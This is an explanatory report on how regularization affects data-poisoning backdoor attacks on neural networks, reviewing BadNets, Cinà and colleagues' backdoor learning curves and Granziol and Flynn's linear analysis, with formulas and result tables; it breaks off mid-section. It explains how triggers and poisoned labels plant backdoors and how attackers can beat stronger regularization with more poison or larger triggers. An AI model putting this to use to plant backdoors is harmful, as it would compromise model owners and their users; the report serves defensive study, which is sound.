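# How regularization changes the way neural networks learn backdoors

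## What are a backdoor, a poison budget and regularization?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On every other input, the model works as its owner expects. One way to plant a backdoor is to add altered examples to the training data, which developers often scrape from the web in quantities too large to check by hand. Regularization is a family of techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Developers use it to make models more accurate on new inputs, usually without considering attackers. But a model learns a backdoor by fitting a small number of unusual training examples, so regularization should also affect how easily an attacker can plant one.

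### The attack and its two measures

The models discussed here are mostly neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's answers on the training examples are from the labels. Training does not check whether the labels are correct.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, exploited this on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images and, as a trigger, lit a single pixel in the bottom-right corner of each copy, which is dark in every ordinary image. They then added the copies to the training set with changed labels, so that a 7 with a bright corner might be labelled as a 1. Across all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit, the attack failed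 on at most 0.09% of triggered test images. The network's error on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a clean network, which classified 99.5% of them correctly. The same method worked on street signs, where a detector classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as speed-limit signs.

Researchers evaluate a backdoor attack with two metrics. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. An owner who tests the model on ordinary data measures only clean accuracy, so the attack depends on keeping it at a normal level.

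Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to train the network and hand it over, and in some cases they had to change the step size or batch size before training would converge. An attacker with that much control can switch regularization off. Regularization can therefore serve as a defence only where the attacker controls some of the data and the owner controls the training, and this report considers that case from here on.

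The poison fraction, φ, is the share of training examples that the attacker has poisoned. In the digit experiment, the attack succeeded with φ at 10%, and as φ grew, error on triggered images fell while error on clean images rose. The poison budget is the smallest fraction or number of poisoned examples an attack needs to reach a stated success rate, such as 90%.

It matters whether a poison budget is a fraction of the training set or a number of examples. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, kept the poisoned share at 1% while changing the size of the training set, and found that the success of the four attacks they tested varied with no consistent trend. A percentage budget therefore means little without the size of the dataset. The effect of a budget also depends on the network being attacked. One backdoor attack in their tests succeeded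 69% of the time against the older type of network on which its inventors had tried it, but as little as 18% of the time against ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier.

### Three plots called learning curves

Researchers call three different plots "learning curves", and much of the apparent disagreement about regularization comes from confusing them.

The poison-fraction curve shows attack success rate against φ, with the training settings held fixed. The poison budget is the value of φ at which the curve reaches the stated success rate. Drawing the curve takes a lot of compute, because each point needs at least one complete training run and usually more. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per experiment and called that a compromise.

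Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) introduced the backdoor learning curve in *Backdoor Learning Curves*. They keep the set of poisoned examples fixed and multiply its contribution to the training loss by a weight β, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (counted in full). The curve shows how the loss on test inputs containing the trigger changes as β rises. An early, steep fall means that the model learns the trigger even when the poisoned examples have little weight. In a two-dimensional toy example, a strongly regularized classifier fitted the poisoned points only when β was close to 1, while a classifier with a tenth of the penalty fitted them at low β.

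The usual learning curve in machine learning plots performance, in this case attack success, against training time. It can shift while the other curves stay the same. A regularized network may need twice as many passes through the data to learn a trigger but still respond to it every time by the end of training, in which case the attacker needs no more poison than before. The poison-fraction curve and the backdoor learning curve bear most directly on what an attacker has to supply. Training time matters here mainly because stopping early is itself a form of regularization.

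### What makes a model stiff

Stiffness is how little a model's decision function can bend to fit its data. A stiff classifier draws smooth, simple boundaries between classes, while a flexible one can separate out a small region around a few unusual points. Several common training choices make a model stiffer.

The oldest is a penalty on large weights. Instead of the loss L(θ) alone, training minimizes L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², where θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖² for the sum of their squares, and λ for the regularization strength. Weight decay starts from the update and leaves the loss alone: at each step it multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one. With learning rate η and decay rate δ, one step of plain gradient descent looks like this in the two cases:

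$$\text{penalty:}\quad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,(\nabla L(\theta_t)+\lambda\theta_t)=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t-\eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

$$\text{weight decay:}\quad \theta_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\theta_t-\eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Set δ = ηλ and the two are the same algorithm. Most deep networks, however, train with something more elaborate. Adam, the most common choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Write m̂ for the running average of the gradient and v̂ for the running average of its square, with ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets the two versions side by side, in slightly simplified form:

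$$\text{Adam with penalty:}\quad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t+\lambda\theta_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

$$\text{AdamW:}\quad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}-\eta\lambda\theta_t$$

With the penalty, the shrinkage term goes through the division too. Take two weights of equal size, one with typical gradients of 1 and the other with typical gradients of 0.01: the penalty shrinks the second about a hundred times as hard. AdamW, the variant with "decoupled" decay, shrinks both at the same rate. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, who introduced AdamW, proved that for optimizers of this kind no choice of λ makes the penalty reproduce weight decay. Momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running sum of past ones, already breaks the exact match, as *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025)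 notes. (Normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, complicate the effect of weight decay further.)

This distinction affects how far one can trust an experiment on backdoors. When Loshchilov and Hutter trained an image classifier using Adam with the penalty, the best non-zero λ did about as well as no penalty, while decoupled decay cut test error by 15% in relative terms. Popular software libraries still called the penalty "weight decay". So if someone turns up the "weight decay" under Adam and the backdoor survives unchanged, that may be because the setting had little effect on the model.

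Values of λ are also hard to compare between papers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 0.1 as typical for training language models with AdamW, while Schwarzschild and colleagues used 0.0002 for image classifiers. The difference in effect is much smaller than this factor of 500, because the shrinkage per step is λ times the learning rate, and Adam-type optimizers usually use far lower learning rates. Training length matters too, since Loshchilov and Hutter found that the best decay rate is smaller for runs with more steps.

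Dropout stiffens a network by a different route. Hinton (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, described the original version, which leaves out a random half of the network's feature detectors on each training case. In the notation of Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, each unit's output y is multiplied by a random r, which equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the next layer receives only the product:

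$$\tilde y = r\,y,\qquad r\sim \text{Bernoulli}(p)$$

Every training example thus passes through a different thinned network. At test time all the units are on, and each unit's outgoing weights are multiplied by p to keep the expected signal the same as in training. Srivastava and colleagues often found it best to drop half of the hidden units and a fifth of the inputs. Because any unit may be dropped, each one has to be useful alongside many different others. This discourages the complex combinations of units that let a network memorize chance features of its training set. On MNIST, dropout reduced a standard network's error from 1.60% to 1.35%.

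Stopping training early works much like adding a penalty, and for simple models the match is nearly exact. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares gradient descent with very small steps, stopped at time t, to ridge regression, which is least squares with a squared-norm penalty. Both shrink the fit most in the directions where the training data vary least. In a direction with variance s, ridge keeps a share s/(s+λ) of the unpenalized fit, and early stopping keeps 1 − e^(−ts). With t = 1/λ, ridge keeps 50% and early stopping 63% when s = λ, and they keep 9.1% and 9.5% when s = λ/10. The paper proves that, with t and λ matched this way, the expected estimation error of the early-stopped model is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) shows that, for any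 schedule of learning rates, the stopped solution also solves a ridge problem with a separate penalty strength for each direction. These theorems are about linear regression and are at best a guide to deep networks.

Linear models suggest why a backdoor might be sensitive to regularization. In these models, a penalty or early stopping suppresses features most when they vary little across the training set. A corner pixel that is dark in every clean image and bright in only a small share φ of the training set is such a feature.

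The last source of stiffness is capacity, the size and form of the model. A network with fewer layers or units has less room to store a rule for the trigger in addition to the main task. Cinà and colleagues treat network size and the number of epochs (passes through the training data) as two ways to control a model's complexity.

### Protecting a model or moving the budget

Suppose a lightly regularized model has a poison-fraction curve that starts near zero, climbs steeply, passes 90% at φ = 1% and then stays flat. If its owner raises λ, the curve may keep its S shape but shift to the right, passing 90% at φ = 4%. The poison budget has then quadrupled, so in a training set of 50,000 images an attacker needs 2,000 doctored images instead of 500 to get the same result. Whether this is an obstacle depends on where the images come from.

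The other possible outcome is protection, where the curve stays close to the floor at every fraction an attacker could plausibly control and clean accuracy holds up. Clean accuracy matters because a model regularized so strongly that it learns nothing will not learn the trigger either. The limit to plausible fractions matters because, at a large enough φ, the relabelled examples become a main part of the training task, and a model that could not learn them would probably be bad at its proper task as well. The two outcomes differ in the range of φ over which the curve stays low, so a large enough shift to the right amounts to protection in practice.

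Measurements at a single poison fraction cannot distinguish the two. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, for ten epochs on poisoned data. At φ = 5%, the attack succeeded on 42% of triggered images against the smaller network and 72% against the larger, so limiting capacity appeared to help substantially. At φ = 15%, the figures were 88% and 94%, so most of the advantage had gone, and the smaller network's clean accuracy was about two points lower. Two values of φ are too few to trace a curve, but this pattern is what we would expect from a shift.

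Their main finding, however, is that simpler classifiers have a region of settings in which clean accuracy is high and the backdoor fails. They recommend that designers regularize as much as they can while accepting a small loss of accuracy. They mapped the region with φ fixed at 10%, which is generous to the attacker, so the result isn't just due to too little poison. The region shrank when they made the trigger larger or more visible. An attacker can therefore respond to stronger regularization with such a trigger as well as with more poison, though a defender can spot that trigger more easily.

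## How is the speed at which a model learns a trigger measured?

Drawing a backdoor learning curve requires a separate training run for each value of β. The backdoor learning slope summarizes the curve as a single number, its steepness at the point where the poisoned examples just begin to influence training. Cinà and colleagues proposed both measures, and their experiments supply much of the evidence that ordinary regularization hinders backdoors. They presented an early version of the work in 2021, and the 2024 journal version adds a third image dataset, stronger triggers and two deep networks.

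### From the training objective to a slope

For each value of β, training looks for the weights θ*(β) that minimize a sum of three terms:

$$\theta^\star(\beta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;L(D,\theta)+\beta\,L(P,\theta)+\lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

D is the clean training set and P is the set of poisoned examples. L is the model's total loss over a set. Ω(θ) is the penalty, usually half the sum of the squared weights, and λ is the regularization strength. At β = 1, the objective is the same as in a real attack. Values between 0 and 1 only approximate a smaller attack. For example, 150 poisoned images at β = 0.5 affect the weights about as much as 75 similar images at β = 1.

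The curve plots L(P_test, θ*(β)), the loss on triggered test images when the attacker's labels count as correct. Changing β affects this loss only through the best weights θ*(β), so the steepness of the curve depends on how those weights change as β grows. Implicit differentiation gives that change without retraining.

At a minimum, the gradient of the whole objective is zero, and this holds for every β:

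$$\nabla L(D,\theta^\star)+\beta\,\nabla L(P,\theta^\star)+\lambda\,\nabla\Omega(\theta^\star)=0$$

When β rises slightly, the middle term grows, and the weights have to shift by just enough to bring the total back to zero. Differentiating the equation with respect to β, and setting β to 0, gives the size of the shift:

$$\nabla L(P,\theta^\star)+H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\beta}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\beta}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla L(P,\theta^\star)$$

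H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the objective. It records how sharply the objective curves upward when the weights move in each direction. The chain rule then yields the steepness of the curve:

$$\left.\frac{dL(P_{\text{test}},\theta^\star(\beta))}{d\beta}\right|_{\beta=0}=-\nabla L(P_{\text{test}},\theta^\star)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(P,\theta^\star)$$

The rightmost factor in the formula describes how the poisoned training examples push the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the weights, which is large where the objective is flat and small where it curves steeply. The leftmost factor converts the change in the weights into a change in the loss on triggered test images.

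Regularization enters through H, which under the squared penalty is the Hessian of the clean loss plus λ in every direction. Suppose a linear classifier works on raw pixels and the trigger sits in a corner that is dark in every clean image. The corner weights then multiply zero in every clean image and don't affect the clean loss, so all the curvature in their directions comes from λ. They therefore start to move at a speed proportional to 1/λ. The gradients of the poisoned images add up, so the speed also grows with the number of poisoned images. If the model's owner raises λ tenfold, the trigger weights start to grow a tenth as fast, and an attacker can restore the original speed with ten times as many poisoned images. These proportions describe only the first instant of learning, but for ridge regression the whole curve has a closed form.

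The raw derivative can be any number, which makes models hard to compare. Cinà and colleagues rescale it with an arctangent:

$$S=-\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\left.\frac{dL(P_{\text{test}},\theta^\star(\beta))}{d\beta}\right|_{\beta=0}\right)$$

The minus sign makes S positive when the loss falls, and the factor 2/π keeps S between −1 and 1. An S near 0 means the model does not learn the trigger when the poison is first introduced. Because the rescaling compresses large values, every model that learns the trigger quickly ends up with an S close to 1. A derivative of −1 gives an S of 0.5, −10 gives 0.94 and −100 gives 0.994.

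The unscaled formula was already known in statistics, where influence functions estimate how much a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more. Koh and Liang brought them into machine learning to find the training examples most responsible for a given prediction. Adding up the influence of every poisoned training image on every triggered test image gives the derivative above. Cinà and colleagues also used influence functions as Koh and Liang did, listing the seven training images with the most influence on a test image. Many of the seven carried the trigger when the classifier was flexible, but not when it was stiff.

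Computing the slope takes one clean model and one calculation. Writing out H in full would be impossible for a network with millions of weights, but approximations avoid this. Because the formula includes P and P_test, a defender has to guess the trigger before using it. The slope also measures a fall in loss, which is not the same as a successful attack. A very confident classifier has a high loss on triggered images before the poison enters, because it confidently predicts a class other than the attacker's target. Its loss can then drop steeply simply because it starts higher.

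### Small problems with exact solutions

The derivation assumes that training reaches a true minimum, which moves smoothly as β changes. Cinà and colleagues therefore worked mainly with convex models, whose objective has no false minima. Three of these are linear, so they separate the classes with a flat boundary: the linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin, logistic regression, and the ridge classifier, which is ridge regression with class labels as targets. The fourth is an SVM with a radial basis function kernel, which compares a new image x with training images x′ using the similarity exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). When γ is large, each training image affects only its close neighbourhood, so the boundary can curve around a few points, while a small γ makes the classifier almost linear.

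Each task was to tell two classes apart, with 1,500 training images and 500 test images. The researchers used three pairs of classes from each of three datasets: the handwritten digits of MNIST (7 against 1, for instance), the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 (airplane against frog), and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the photograph collection ImageNet (tench, a fish, against garbage truck). The classifiers received raw pixel values on MNIST. On the other two datasets they received features from AlexNet, an image network that others had already trained, so the "linear model" there is a linear layer on top of a fixed deep network.

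The attack trained the classifier to swap the two classes when an image contained a trigger. This needs a separate trigger for each class, because a patch adds the same amount to a linear classifier's score whatever else is in the image. One patch therefore cannot push 7s toward 1 and 1s toward 7 at once. On MNIST the trigger was a random patch of 3×3 pixels in the lower right corner, or 6×6 in the stronger version. On CIFAR-10 it was 8×8 or 16×16 pixels, the larger covering a quarter of the image. On Imagenette it was a faint pattern over the whole image, with a maximum intensity of 10, which is almost imperceptible, or 75.

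The learning curves use φ values of 1%, 10% and 20%, or 15, 150 and 300 of the 1,500 images. The slopes use a φ of 10%. For the linear models, the paper reports testing ten values of λ between 0.0001 and 100, with the range starting at 0.00001 on Imagenette. For the kernel SVM, it reports combining ten values of λ between 0.1 and 100 with five values of γ, which ranged from 0.0005 to 0.05 on MNIST, 0.0001 to 0.01 on CIFAR-10, and 0.00001 to 0.001 on Imagenette.

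These λ values are much larger than the weight decay of 0.0002 that Schwarzschild and colleagues used for image classifiers, partly because the objective above sums the loss over the training set, while neural network training usually averages it. With 1,500 training images, λ = 1,000 corresponds to a penalty of about 0.67 on an averaged loss, which is still very strong.

### Smaller penalties, steeper curves

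The loss on clean test images barely changed as the poison gained weight, even at high φ, as long as the classifier was flexible enough to learn both tasks. The loss on triggered images fell earlier with a smaller λ, a larger φ, or a bigger or more visible trigger. With a flexible classifier, a low poison fraction was enough to make it fall. In the kernel SVM, lowering γ flattened the curve just as raising λ did.

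When Cinà and colleagues plotted one point for each setting at φ = 10%, settings with a higher slope tended to have a higher attack success rate. The slopes of the ridge classifiers on MNIST ranged from around 10⁻⁷ to about 0.1, so the measure clearly separates stiff settings from flexible ones for convex models. As a check independent of the slope, they also trained kernel SVMs on poisoned data at every combination of λ and γ. They again found a region of high clean accuracy and low attack success, and its position depended more on λ than on γ.

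The printed success rates come from the early version, in which Cinà and colleagues compared one large and one small λ for each linear classifier, with φ at 10%:

| Task | Classifier | Large λ | Attack success rate | Small λ | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 vs 1 | Ridge | 1,000 | 3% | 1 | 100% |
| MNIST, 7 vs 1 | Linear SVM | 100 | 19% | 0.1 | 96% |
| MNIST, 7 vs 1 | Logistic | 10 | 28% | 0.01 | 96% |
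| CIFAR-10, airplane vs frog | Ridge | 10,000 | 27% | 100 | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, airplane vs frog | Linear SVM | 10,000 | 32% | 0.1 | 92% |
| CIFAR-10, airplane vs frog | Logistic | 1,000 | 42% | 0.1 | 93% |

The results were similar for the other four pairs of classes. In all 18 comparisons, the success rate was lower with the larger λ. On MNIST, it was between 2% and 31% with the larger λ and between 91% and 100% with the smaller one. On CIFAR-10, it was between 27% and 45% with the larger λ and between 85% and 95% with the smaller one.

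The CIFAR-10 figures are much less reassuring than those for MNIST. In a two-class problem, random guessing would send half of the triggered images to the attacker's class, while a clean classifier with 95% accuracy would send about 5% there by mistake. A rate of 42% therefore means the backdoor is weakened but still present.

The two settings in each comparison also differ by a factor of at least 100, and by 100,000 for the SVM on CIFAR-10, so the table doesn't show where between them the backdoor stops working. Values don't carry over from one task to another either. A ridge classifier with λ = 100 is highly vulnerable on CIFAR-10, while a logistic classifier with a tenth of that penalty resists the attack fairly well on MNIST.

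Cinà and colleagues report that clean accuracy stayed above 90% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at every setting except one, a kernel SVM with λ = 10 and γ = 0.05, which fell to 75%. The 90% threshold is loose for a task as easy as telling a 7 from a 1, since a model could drop from 99% to 91% and still pass while making nine times as many errors. In the journal version, Cinà and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as negligible. They advise regularizing as much as possible while keeping accuracy acceptable, but leave the model's owner to decide what is acceptable.

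### A sentence that points the other way

One statement in the journal version contradicts this. Cinà and colleagues write about the region where clean accuracy is high and the backdoor fails: "For linear classifiers, this region equals low-regularized classifiers." In the next sentence, they place the same region at high λ and strong regularization for the kernel SVM. If the quoted sentence were right, regularization would make linear models easier to backdoor, and the general conclusion would hold only for kernels.

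The table above does not show this if its λ labels are correct. They could in principle be inverted, because SVM software usually takes a parameter C that multiplies the loss instead of the penalty, so that λ = 1/C and a small C means strong regularization. If someone had printed C under the name λ, the ridge classifier with a 3% success rate would be the lightly regularized one.

The loss values show that the λ labels are correct in the MNIST plots that Cinà and colleagues drew for logistic regression. A strong penalty keeps a classifier's weights small, so it is never very confident and its loss on a wrong answer stays modest. With a weak penalty, that loss can be very large. The loss axis runs to 5 for λ = 10 and to 15 for λ = 0.01, so the classifier with the larger λ has the smaller weights, as expected. The linear models that resist the backdoor are therefore the strongly regularized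 ones.

The odd sentence is most likely left over from a mix-up between λ and C that appears several times across the different versions. In 2021, Cinà and colleagues placed the best trade-off where "λ and γ are small, i.e., when the classifier is strongly regularized", which makes sense only if λ there means C. The journal version corrects this for the kernel SVM, but the captions to the lists of influential images still give the flexible MNIST classifier λ = 0.01 and the stiff one λ = 0.001. Those values are again reversed for λ but would be in the right order for C.

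The reported ranges fit the same explanation. The journal version gives 100 as the upper limit of λ for linear models, but some of its plots use λ = 10,000 on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on Imagenette. These values are the inverses of 0.0001 and 0.00001, the lower limits of the reported ranges, which is what we would expect if the ranges referred to C. (One ridge plot on CIFAR-10 uses 100,000, which does not fit.) Anyone reproducing the result should use the λ values printed on the plots and ignore the stated ranges and the sentence about low regularization.

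### Why the trigger costs weight

Cinà and colleagues explain the protective effect by complexity: to learn a backdoor in addition to its main task, a classifier has to make its decision function more complex, and a strongly regularized classifier cannot. To test this they tracked two quantities as β rose from 0 to 1. The first is the size of the weight vector, ρ = ‖θ*(β)‖. The second, ν, measures how far the weight vector has turned away from its clean direction, on a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete reversal:

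$$\nu=\frac12\left(1-\frac{\theta^\star(0)^{\top}\theta^\star(\beta)}{\|\theta^\star(0)\|\,\|\theta^\star(\beta)\|}\right)$$

ρ grew as the linear classifiers learned the backdoor, and the growth was visible in the weights. Compared with a clean linear SVM on MNIST, a poisoned one had acquired large weights in the bottom right corner, where the trigger sits.

For a linear model on raw pixels, the reason can be worked out by hand. Suppose a triggered 7 must gain an amount a in its score before the classifier calls it a 1, and suppose the trigger consists of k fully bright pixels. The smallest penalty that provides this gain is λa²/(2k), which comes from giving each trigger pixel a weight of a/k. Training adds these weights only if they reduce the loss on the poisoned images by more than the penalty. A larger λ increases the penalty, while more poisoned images increase the total reduction in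 loss. A larger trigger lowers the penalty, since going from 3×3 to 6×6 pixels quadruples k and cuts the penalty to a quarter.

This calculation explains why the protective region shrinks when the trigger gets stronger, which Cinà and colleagues found for patch size on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and for visibility on Imagenette. By the same reasoning, keeping the old level of resistance against the larger patch takes about four times the penalty, and at some point raising the penalty begins to hurt the main task. The calculation also supports the view that regularization changes how many poisoned images an attack needs, since in it an attacker can still overcome a larger penalty by poisoning more images.

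For linear models, the experiment adds a little less to the arithmetic than it may seem. The penalty limits ρ, so ρ will grow little in a strongly penalized model, whatever the model is learning. The more informative finding is that learning the trigger requires ρ to grow, but there are exceptions. On one MNIST pair, 5 against 2, the classifier learned the backdoor without becoming more complex. Cinà and colleagues explain that the clean classifier was already quite complex before poisoning.

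The kernel SVM is the more important exception. With a large γ and a small λ, it learned the backdoor with no marked increase in ρ, because a narrow kernel can already bend the boundary around the triggered images. Its weights had to grow only when γ was small, which makes it behave almost like a linear model. A squared-norm penalty is therefore good at limiting backdoors that require larger weights, but less effective when the model is flexible enough to learn them without that growth. Deep networks are very flexible, but Cinà and colleagues do not measure ρ for them. A weight's effect on a network's output depends on its layer, so the overall size of the weights is not a reliable measure of complexity.

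### What happens to the slope in deep networks

In the deep-network experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two pre-trained residual networks, ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-50, on all ten classes of Imagenette for 10 or 50 epochs, with φ at 5% or 15%. They list a learning rate, a momentum and a batch size but no weight decay, and they did not vary weight decay. The experiment therefore bears on model stiffness in the broad sense, but cannot show the effect of a penalty such as weight decay.

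The exact formula for the slope is unstable in deep networks, so Cinà and colleagues replaced it with a finite difference. They trained the network once at β = 0 and once at a small value β = h, then divided the change in loss by h:

$$\left.\frac{dL}{d\beta}\right|_{\beta=0}\approx\frac{L(P_{\text{test}},\theta^\star(h))-L(P_{\text{test}},\theta^\star(0))}{h}$$

The experiments used four values of h, from 0.01 to 1. The smallest value comes closest to the definition of a slope. With h = 1, the result is the total fall in loss from the clean network to the fully poisoned one.

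| Network | φ | Epochs | Slope, h = 0.01 | Slope, h = 1 | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 10 | 0.9955 | 0.9026 | 42% | 95.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 50 | 0.9986 | 0.9281 | 53% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 10 | 0.9965 | 0.9169 | 72% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 50 | 0.9992 | 0.9377 | 81% | 98.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 10 | 0.9955 | 0.9189 | 88% | 95.7% |
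| ResNet-18 | 15% | 50 | 0.9987 | 0.9384 | 89% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 10 | 0.9966 | 0.9231 | 94% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 50 | 0.9992 | 0.9403 | 95% | 98.9% |

The success rates follow the expected order. At φ = 5%, the attack's success rate was 28 to 30 percentage points higher against the larger network. Training five times as long raised it by 11 points for the smaller network and 9 for the larger, so network size mattered more than training time. At φ = 15%, the longer training made almost no difference.

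At h = 0.01, however, all eight slopes lie between 0.9955 and 0.9992, and they do not rank the networks by vulnerability. ResNet-18 after 10 epochs has the same slope at both poison fractions, although the attack succeeds 42% of the time at one and 88% at the other. ResNet-18 after 50 epochs at φ = 5% has a higher slope than ResNet-50 after 10 epochs at the same φ, but the attack succeeds less often on it (53% against 72%).

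The arctangent compresses the differences between the networks. Undoing it gives a raw derivative of about −140 for the lowest slope in the column and about −800 for the highest. This means that giving the poisoned images one hundredth of their full weight had already lowered the loss on triggered images by about 1.4 in one network and about 8 in the other. The raw derivatives differ nearly sixfold, while the slopes differ only in the third decimal place. But even with the raw values, the ranking depends mainly on the number of epochs and hardly at all on φ, so removing the rescaling would not fix it.

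A likely reason is the confidence effect described earlier. A network that has trained for 50 epochs is more confident in its clean answers than one that has trained for 10, so its loss against the attacker's labels starts higher and has further to fall. The column for h = 1 supports this reading. It ranks networks correctly by attack success rate when they have trained for the same number of epochs, but not when the number of epochs differs. For example, ResNet-18 at φ = 5% and 50 epochs has a larger total fall in loss than ResNet-50 at φ = 15% and 10 epochs, but its attack success rate is 53%, compared with 94% for ResNet-50. Cinà and colleagues observe that larger values of h give more evidence of the effect of epochs and poison fraction, but h = 1 requires training on the full poisoned set, and by then one could measure the attack success rate directly.

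The choice of task may also make the stiffer networks look better than they would on other tasks. Standard pre-trained ResNets were trained on ImageNet, which contains all ten Imagenette classes, so they had little left to learn about the clean task during fine-tuning. A small network on a short schedule could therefore keep a clean accuracy near 96% and still have too little time to learn the trigger. A model that starts from random weights has to learn the clean task and the trigger in the same run, so shortening its training would reduce clean accuracy far more.

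The slope is also hard to interpret when weight decay varies. Basu and colleagues, whose results Cinà and colleagues cite as a reason for caution, found that weight decay and the choice of test image both strongly affect influence functions in deep networks. If the slope fell when an experimenter raised a ResNet's weight decay, the cause could be the estimate rather than greater resistance to the trigger. Finite differences avoid the unstable inverse Hessian, but they still measure loss, which depends on how confident the network is, and weight decay changes that confidence. To learn how weight decay affects a backdoor in a deep network, one has to train on poisoned data at several values of λ and φ and measure attack success directly.

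## What does the mathematics of linear models predict when the penalty is raised?

In the experiments of Cinà and colleagues, a larger λ made the attack less successful in all 18 comparisons between linear classifiers. A linear model trained with squared loss has an exact formula for its best weights, so under simple assumptions about the data one can calculate the attack success rate for any λ and φ without training a model. These calculations show, however, that a larger penalty usually weakens a trigger but can also strengthen it slightly, depending on what else the model has to learn.

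The λ values in this section apply to a loss averaged over the training set, so they are not directly comparable with those of Cinà and colleagues.

### A trigger hidden in pure noise

The simplest training set for such a calculation has labels that are unrelated to the inputs. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) uses n inputs, each a list of p independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Half of the inputs have the label +1 and half have −1. An attacker picks inputs with the label −1, enough to make up a share φ of the whole training set, adds a trigger αv to each and changes the label to +1. Here v is a fixed vector of length 1 and α is the trigger's strength.

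The model is ridge regression. It gives an input x the score θ·x and answers +1 when the score is above zero. The score of a new input with the trigger has two parts:

$$\theta\cdot(x+\alpha v)=\theta\cdot x+\alpha\,(\theta\cdot v)$$

The model puts weight θ·v on the trigger direction, so its response to the trigger is α(θ·v). The other term, θ·x, is random because x is noise, and its standard deviation is ‖θ‖, the length of the weight vector. The attack succeeds when the response is large enough to make the sum of the two terms positive.

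Granziol and Flynn prove that when n and p are both large, with p/n = c, the score follows a normal distribution. Its mean and variance depend on a function from random matrix theory:

$$g=\frac{c-1-\lambda+\sqrt{(1-c+\lambda)^2+4\lambda c}}{2\lambda c}$$

A finite sample of noise varies a little more in some directions than in others, and g is the average of 1/(s+λ) over the variances s in all these directions. With a few terms rearranged, the formulas for a triggered input are:

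$$\text{mean}=\frac{\varphi\alpha^2 g}{(1+cg)\,\bigl(1+\varphi\alpha^2(1-\lambda g)\bigr)}$$

$$\text{variance}=c\,\frac{d(\lambda g)}{d\lambda}\left[1-\varphi+\varphi\,\frac{1+\varphi\alpha^2/c}{\bigl(1+\varphi\alpha^2(1-\lambda g)\bigr)^2}\right]$$

In the May 2025 version of the paper, which Granziol and Flynn revised in January 2026, the mean has an extra factor of 2, apparently by mistake. The proof relies on the original labels cancelling out over the training set, but the poisoned inputs all come from the −1 half, so their labels don't cancel. With the extra factor, the response could approach 2 even though the model is fitted to labels of size 1. The factor is the same at every λ, so it doesn't change whether a larger penalty helps or hurts the attacker, but it makes the attack look stronger than it is at any given φ.

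MNIST has 784 pixels per image and 60,000 training images, which makes c about 0.013. For c this small, g is close to 1/(1+λ) and the formulas become much simpler:

$$\text{mean}\approx\frac{\varphi\alpha^2}{1+\lambda+\varphi\alpha^2},\qquad \text{variance}\approx\left(\frac{\text{mean}}{\alpha}\right)^2+\frac{c}{(1+\lambda)^2}$$

At small φ, the response grows in proportion to φ. Once φα² is large compared with 1+λ, the response levels off near 1, the attacker's chosen label. The poison-fraction curve has the same shape, but it starts at 50% because a clean model does no better than chance on noise. Granziol and Flynn saw a similar rise and plateau in a regression on MNIST, with a 2×2 square in the corner as the trigger, and in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet.

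Granziol and Flynn also show that the trigger weight θ·v rises with φ and falls with λ, although φ has by far the larger effect. The penalty works as a defence when judged by this weight, but they report that the attack success rate has no consistent relationship with λ in general. With c at its MNIST value and φ near 1%, where the attack neither fails nor succeeds outright, they found that a larger λ tends to make the attack more successful. They see the same tendency when they vary weight decay in a deep network.

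### Why a smaller response can still flip the label

An example shows how this happens. Take c = 0.013, φ = 1% and a trigger of strength 5, a value chosen here to put the attack near the top of the steep part of its curve. The formulas above then give:

| λ | Mean response | Standard deviation of the score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.121 | 95.0% |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.061 | 96.5% |
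| 9 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 97.5% |

Between λ = 0 and λ = 9, the response falls to about an eighth of its size, while the random part falls to about a tenth. The threshold is at zero, so only the sign of the score affects the classification. If a penalty halved every weight, every score would also halve and the model would classify every input as before.

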